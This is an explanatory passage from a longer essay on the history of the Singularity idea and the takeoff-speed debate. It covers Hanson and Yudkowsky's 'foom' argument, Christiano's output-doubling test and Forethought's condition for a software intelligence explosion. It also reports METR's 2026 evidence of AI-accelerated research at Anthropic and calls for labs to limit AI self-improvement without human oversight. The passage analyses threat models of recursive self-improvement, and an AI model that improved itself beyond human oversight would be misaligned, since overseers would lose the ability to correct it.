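Transhumanists mostly used the charge of religion to argue against the idea of sudden change. Sullivan did not object to moving his own mind into a computer. But when Yudkowsky protested at being called a Rapturist, Sullivan quoted Yudkowsky's phrase "infinite speed" back to him and asked whether he really didn't believe in S-curves. Max More thought the Singularity was especially likely to become a substitute for salvation if people expected it at a specific time, and even more likely if they thought other people's work made it inevitable. Sandberg objected to claims of unknowability, which he compared to appeals to the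 will of God.

Outsiders didn't make the same distinction. Lanier and Geraci both made Kurzweil a main target, although he projected smooth curves and never expected infinite growth. But he did offer a date and the hope of living forever. Around 2010, a Facebook group called Singularity 2045 asked its members to send a message about the Singularity to friends or strangers on the first day of every month, at 20:45 or earlier. The group treated 2045 as its "deadline" and believed that greater awareness would make the event come sooner. The date came from Kurzweil, who had by then accepted that there would be no discrete event.

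A fixed date seems to have done more than speed to attract the charge of religion. Damien Broderick, who took the Singularity seriously, wrote in 1998 that it was a pity it was expected so close to the dates superstitious people gave for the end of the world. Like Kurzweil, Max More promised an ageless life, but in stages and without a fixed date, and hardly anybody called his surge a rapture. The comparison is imperfect because Kurzweil was far more famous and would have attracted more criticism of every kind even if he had never named a year.

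## The argument over takeoff speed, 2008 to December 2026

In the 1990s, "sudden" could mean anything from an afternoon to a generation, so neither side could be proved wrong. From 2008, several people restated the dispute in terms that could be tested against events.

### One project or a whole economy

Hanson and Yudkowsky resumed their old argument in late 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a blog they both wrote for at the time. In a post titled "Recursive Self-Improvement", Yudkowsky said he expected a fast and local jump in some AI's ability, which he called "foom". He used "fast" to mean weeks or hours rather than years or decades, and "local" to mean that one machine would pull so far ahead of everything else on Earth that a single small project could end up more powerful than all its rivals combined.

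Hanson objected more to the claim that takeoff would be local than to the claim that it would be fast, since he had already suggested that the world economy might one day double in weeks. He argued that useful ideas spread because companies sell their better tools or competitors copy them, and that no company had ever outgrown the rest of the world by keeping its improvements to itself. He therefore expected many developers to speed up together as they bought from and learned from each other. Yudkowsky replied that when human brains improved through evolution, chimpanzees did not benefit. He thought an AI that rewrote its own code would similarly have little need to trade.

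They also disagreed about what makes a mind capable. Yudkowsky concluded that a few changes in design can make an enormous difference, because human and chimpanzee brains share a general plan and the species are only a few million years apart. Hanson thought most ability comes from a huge stock of detailed knowledge and small improvements, which no team can acquire in a weekend. He admired Cyc, a project whose staff had spent decades typing common-sense facts into a computer.

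Yudkowsky and Hanson were both partly right about the AI that people went on to build. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), the chief scientist of OpenAI, describes the many methods of modern AI as ways to harness one "much simpler and less interpretable process", which is training a system to predict a very large body of data. The success of such a simple, general method supports Yudkowsky's view. But the method works only with an immense amount of material that people wrote, which is close to what Hanson wanted from Cyc, except that nobody had to enter it by hand.

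### Christiano's measure

In his 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds", Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, proposed a test that doesn't require a definition of intelligence. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within one year, and fast otherwise. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. World output has recently grown by about 3% a year, so even a "slow" takeoff would be far quicker than anything in economic history.

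Christiano expected a slow takeoff. He argued that before anyone builds an AI that can transform the world, somebody will build a slightly worse one that is already worth a great deal of money, so large effects should show up in the economy early. Yudkowsky disagreed when the two discussed the essay in 2021. He thought that laws and habits might keep AI out of much of the economy until it was so capable that those barriers no longer mattered, in which case people would get no warning from economic output.

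Christiano's measure classifies some of the older scenarios unexpectedly. If output follows the simplest hyperbola and would become infinite in eight years, it doubles over the first four years, then over the next two, then over the one after that, so it counts as slow. Hanson's growth modes count as fast if the change from one to the next is sharp, because the economy goes from 3% growth to doubling every few weeks with no four-year doubling in between. Yet Hanson expected no single project to pull ahead, and Christiano's test doesn't measure who ends up in control, only how much warning there is in economic growth.

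A bet on world output can't be settled quickly, so Christiano and Yudkowsky also gave odds that an AI would reach a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. Christiano said 8% and Yudkowsky said more than 16%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that score in July 2025. By Bayes' rule, this result should about double the odds one gives to Yudkowsky's way of forecasting over Christiano's. The gain is modest because neither of them thought the event likely.

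### When software improves itself

In his 1965 argument, Good did not state the condition under which each improvement would make the next at least as easy. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Forethought, a research group that studies how advanced AI might change the world, states one that researchers can try to measure. The paper considers what happens once AI systems do all the work of improving AI software while the stock of chips stays the same. Progress then accelerates if each doubling of research effort yields more than one doubling of software capability.

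Let r be the number of doublings of capability that one doubling of research effort yields. To double capability once, total effort then has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). But doubling capability also doubles the amount of research the machines can do. Each doubling of capability therefore takes

2^(1/r)/2

times as long as the one before. That is less than 1 if r is above 1, and the doublings then come faster and faster.

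If r = 1.2 and the first doubling takes six months, the next requires 1.78 times as much work from twice as many researchers. It therefore takes 0.89 times as long, or 5.3 months, and the tenth doubling takes about two months. If r = 0.8 instead, the second doubling requires 2.38 times as much work. Twice as many researchers need 7.1 months to finish it, and the tenth doubling takes well over two years.

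| r | First four doublings (months) | Tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 | 6, 3.6, 2.2, 1.3 | 2 days | 15 months |
| 1.2 | 6, 5.3, 4.8, 4.2 | 2 months | 3.1 years |
| 1 | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6 months | 5 years |
| 0.8 | 6, 7.1, 8.5, 10.1 | 2.4 years | 12 years |
| 0.4 | 6, 17, 48, 136 | 5,800 years | 9,000 years |

The highest and lowest values of r in the table come from *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, in which Davidson and Houlden estimate r at 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. With the same first step, a thousandfold improvement in software would take 15 months at the top of that range and nine thousand years at the bottom, so the estimate doesn't settle whether takeoff would be sudden or gradual. Epoch AI's estimates for several areas of AI run from 0.8 to 3.5. Forethought gives the software loop alone about a 50% chance of accelerating.

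This is another form of the blow-up condition from Yudkowsky's old series of doublings. If each doubling takes 15% more work than the last, as Bloom and colleagues found for chips, r is about 5. Forethought reports the same figure, about five doublings of computing per dollar for each doubling of research into hardware. It therefore raises its odds to 75% if machines also take over chip design, and to 90% if robots build the factories. These odds don't account for regulation or war.

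Chips improve more readily than software by this measure, but each round of improvement takes longer. New chip technology takes many months to reach the factory and new factories take years to build, while a leading AI model takes about three months to train. At r = 1.2, the seventh doubling in the example would take three months. If every doubling needed its own training run, doubling times would stop shrinking at that point, and growth would become exponential, at sixteenfold a year. Forethought guesses that software could improve about a trillionfold, or forty doublings, before it reaches physical limits. If no doubling could take less than three months, that would take almost eleven years. So a takeoff can be soft even when r is above 1. Forethought thinks the lags may shorten, because some improvements don't need a new training run, and it considers a doubling every day or so conceivable.

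Even with a value below 1, progress would jump when machines took over the research, and then slow down.

### Chips and experiments

The main objection to a software explosion is that AI researchers need chips as well as ideas, because they test ideas by training models. If a laboratory doubles its researchers and buys no chips, each researcher can run only half as many experiments. Suppose r is 2 when researchers and chips double together, and both matter equally. Doubling the researchers alone is then worth only half a doubling of effort, and r drops to 1, which is the threshold. Forethought's 1.2 refers to thinking alone, so it already allows for some of this, but nobody knows whether it allows for enough. The shortage of experiments could also get worse as thinking becomes more plentiful.

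Writing more code doesn't speed up research by the same amount. At Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, staff contributed eight times as much code a day as before they had AI. A researcher at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, concluded from this only that coding agents had plausibly made individual researchers more than twice as productive, according to a summary in METR's *Notes*.

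Some improvements also help only in very large models. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers. A design that uses only part of a model at a time might make a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and a run a hundred thousand times larger four times as efficient. Some apparent progress in software would then come from buying more chips, and would disappear if the stock of chips stayed fixed. Davidson accepts the objection but thinks it makes little difference, because companies probably measure their progress every few months, and the size of their training runs doesn't change much in that time. He is guessing about how they measure, and he asks them to publish the data that would settle it.

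### "The Gentle Singularity"

In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, published an essay called "The Gentle Singularity". It begins, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." Yet he described the change as a smooth exponential curve, which "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards". He expected people to get used to each new wonder and then demand the next. He called AI researchers' use of AI a "larval version" of self-improving AI.

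Vinge's admirers had used the horizon to mean that nobody could see what lay on the other side. Altman used it to mean that travellers can't turn back and that they notice nothing special as they cross. He clearly didn't think the far side was hidden, because he predicted that AI systems would work out new insights in 2026, which they did, and that robots might be able to do tasks in the real world in 2027. The essay thus combines Vinge's vocabulary with Kurzweil's curve and something close to More's surge.

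Altman did not use the word consistently in the eighteen months after he placed humanity past the horizon. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (ABC News, 2026) quotes him as saying on a podcast in July 2026, "We're now, like, in the singularity." *Sam Altman says the singularity is near and AI labs need shared limits* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that on another podcast, released on 6 December, he agreed with people in San Francisco who thought the world was "on the eve of the singularity".

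Journalists also defined "singularity" in different ways. ABC News took it to mean that AI can improve itself, while Stanciuc took it to mean that change outruns people's ability to follow it. Sceptics of Altman's July remark had the first meaning in mind. *Sam Altman says AI has entered 'singularity' era* (Mullick, 2026) reports their reply that fast progress doesn't show that machines are improving themselves without people, who still set the goals, build the infrastructure and judge the results. They were right by that definition. Altman's claim under the second definition depends on whose ability to follow change he meant, a general point that Chislenko had made in 1998.

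In December Altman said that the next models would invent things in an order that would probably be "very unpredictable", but that "the trend seems certain at this point". This is a moderate and sensible version of the prediction horizon, since people can know how quickly a field is moving without knowing what it will find. He was less cheerful than in July. He was not very confident that AI that builds better AI would go well for people, and he wanted laboratories to agree on limits to how fast it improves itself. Two days earlier, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), had written in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that developers must avoid such self-improvement without human oversight. Vinge had doubted that competitors could ever agree to hold back, and by the end of 2026 they had got no further than discussing what to measure.

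### Is AI progress speeding up?

The largest figure for acceleration comes from OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, before the later training that turns it into a useful assistant. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. According to the scores in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-4, from 2023, scored about 0.91, and a model that scored about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. That improvement would take nearly seven years at the old rate and one year at the new rate.

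But the old rate was unusually slow. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong suggested that OpenAI had failed for two years to make its pretraining runs larger. It then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated human research at once, using computing power that was already available. If so, the factor of seven compares a period of stalled progress with a period of catching up. From GPT-3.5 to the model at 0.76, the loss fell by about 0.06 a year on average. The recent rate is more than twice that, which is still fast but much less startling than a factor of seven.

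Loss also leaves out everything a model learns after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability, according to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewarded for success. Two indexes that combine many tests of ability show no sudden change like the one in loss. METR tentatively attributes this mismatch to differences in how well models use long outputs, as the Swedish news site Techkoll reported in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). One ingredient of AI is clearly improving much faster than before, but it doesn't follow that AI as a whole is improving seven times as fast.

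Tests of ability suggest that the pace of progress has come closer to doubling. METR measures the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. *METR Time Horizons* reports that this length used to double every seven months, but doubled about every three and a half months in models from 2024 and 2025. Annual growth therefore rose from a factor of 3.3 to a factor of about ten.

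METR's most detailed evidence comes from inside Anthropic, where METR staff spent eleven weeks with internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's own capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI's contribution to the research explained about 80% of the current speed-up.

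Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR also reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, so Anthropic's AI development still depended on people.

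These findings partly answer the objection about chips. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) reasons that if experiments were an extreme bottleneck, extra thinking would have achieved almost nothing without faster growth in computing power. Instead, progress doubled. A shortage of chips might still stop the speed-up at several times today's pace, and a doubling is too small to test that. Davidson became moderately more confident in a software explosion, but wrote that it "could still go either way".

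A blogger raised a more awkward objection in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a thread that was still running in late 2026. OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast, but this happened in 2024, when the company introduced models that reason at length before they answer. Coding agents were too weak then to deserve the credit. Anthropic's rate of improvement doubled about a year later. Each company therefore sped up once, and the field's leading models are not improving four times as fast as they used to. Perhaps Anthropic just benefited from the same training method later, and its AI researchers had little to do with the speedup. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also dates an acceleration to around the arrival of reasoning models, but it found none on a test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training had not focused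 on.

Under Forethought's condition, the pace has to keep rising if r is above 1 and machines do the research, so a single change from one steady pace to a faster one is not enough. If the pace doubled in one year and did not change in the next, that would fit a good new training method. A second doubling, and then a third that came sooner, would be hard to explain without a feedback loop. By December 2026 the public data contained only one change of pace per company, which is too few to tell the two explanations apart, because the early stage of a loop would look the same.

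The same history gives some support to both sides of the 2008 debate. Training models to reason was a single insight that doubled a leading company's pace, as Yudkowsky would have expected. But a rival reached the same pace about a year later, as Hanson would have expected. Still, a one-year lead would outlast a takeoff that lasted weeks, and the companies may keep a growing share of their best work to themselves.

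### A proof, and slow change elsewhere

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. The proof, which he found with Claude, consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community confirmed it was correct, as the Chinese outlet Huxiu reported in *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026).

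The proof shows that AI can contribute at the top of a hard field, though one result can't establish how fast AI is progressing. Vinge's argument for speed is strongest in mathematics, where better thinking turns into results almost directly because mathematicians don't wait for laboratory results or deliveries and a computer can check their work. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, took the proof as a sign that superintelligence was arriving. He then listed what AI still lacked: practical knowledge of particular fields, working pipelines and experiments. That list fits Max More's 1998 argument for gradual change.

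Test scores can overstate how well AI agents do ordinary work. In March 2026 METR found that project maintainers would reject about half of the code changes that recent AI agents had written and that had passed a standard programming benchmark's tests. METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic also rests on well-specified tasks, and METR was unsure how closely scores on those tasks track ability in the wider world.

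The effect on jobs was visible but small. In July 2026 ABC News reported that employers in fields as different as technology and air travel had blamed AI for thousands of recent job cuts. Employers in the United States normally lay off or dismiss more than 1.5 million people a month, so a few thousand more barely change the total. Counts of cuts blamed on AI miss companies that don't replace people who leave, but they can also include cuts that companies would have made anyway, with AI as a convenient excuse.

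By Christiano's measure, takeoff has not begun. World output would have to grow about six times as fast as it does now to double in four years. He could fairly answer that the AI of 2026 is still too unreliable to be worth that much. But Yudkowsky warned that economic growth might not speed up before a takeoff, and a machine that helps to prove the Riemann hypothesis while the economy grows at 3% also fits that warning.

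### Vinge's signs

Vinge named several signs that would come before the Singularity, and enough of them are specific to check.

| Vinge's forecast | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Superhuman intelligence within thirty years of 1993 | Missed |
| Superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | Open until 2030 |
| Programmers turn to unpredictable methods borrowed from biology | Correct |
| Automation takes over higher and higher-level jobs | Correct for some tasks, but for few whole jobs |
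| Widespread technological unemployment | Not so far |
| Progress surprises even the researchers responsible | Partly correct |
| Critics of machine intelligence keep getting good press | Correct, but would have been anyway |

His 1998 forecast about methods is his best. Programmers built the most capable systems by training artificial neural networks, whose workings they understand poorly, as Pachocki concedes when he refers to a less interpretable process.

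There is also some evidence of surprise. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and one well-known forecaster had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. When OpenAI published its loss curve, Yudkowsky remarked that "not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where" on it. But Vinge meant that the Singularity itself might surprise its makers, while these people were surprised only by the speed of progress.

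Whether Vinge's prediction comes true within his window depends partly on what counts as superhuman. He pictured minds on a scale, with dogs below humans and superhuman minds above them. Claude is far better than nearly all humans at mathematics, but it could not yet take over the most important parts of Anthropic's research, so it has no single place on that scale. A fair reading of his definition requires a mind that outdoes people at nearly everything, and no public model does that.

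Vinge's forecast has four years left to run, until the end of 2030. According to Huxiu, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of tasks that take a person two to four hours in October 2026, up from 23% in March. If agents now have about an even chance of completing a three-hour task, and that length keeps doubling every three and a half months, it will reach about twenty years of full-time work by the end of 2030. Anyone who believes that projection should expect Vinge to be right. But Vinge told programmers in 2005 not to trust any extrapolation of a trend, and this one assumes nearly fourteen more doublings and is based on tasks far better specified than most work.

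### More's brakes

Max More had expected experiments, physical construction, money and slow institutions to hold back even a superintelligence. Most of these limits applied in 2026. Roughly as he described, progress was fast in mathematics, which needs only thought, and slow in the rest of the economy, where change depends on other people. Even in software, somebody has to check the machines' work, and maintainers would reject much of it.

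The constraints on progress were much weaker inside the companies that build AI. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration there over the following year, though Anthropic removed the details. This is a gap in More's argument, because a self-improving machine can get better for some time without customers or factories.

Money had not held anyone back much either, though More had counted on customers as a brake. The combined revenue of the leading AI companies grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8 times in early 2026, according to Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* This acceleration came from the changing mix of companies rather than a feedback loop. OpenAI grew at a steady three to four times a year and Anthropic at a steady ten, so total growth sped up as Anthropic became a larger share of the total.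 Hanson's sum of exponentials behaves in the same way. The acceleration ends once Anthropic makes up most of the total, unless its own growth rate rises.

More doubted that machines would help to raise machine intelligence, given that the humans who studied intelligence had failed to raise their own. This is now his weakest point, because machines already help if METR's guess of 80% is even half right. He was closer in expecting people and computers to work together in large groups, since people at Anthropic still directed the research in 2026.
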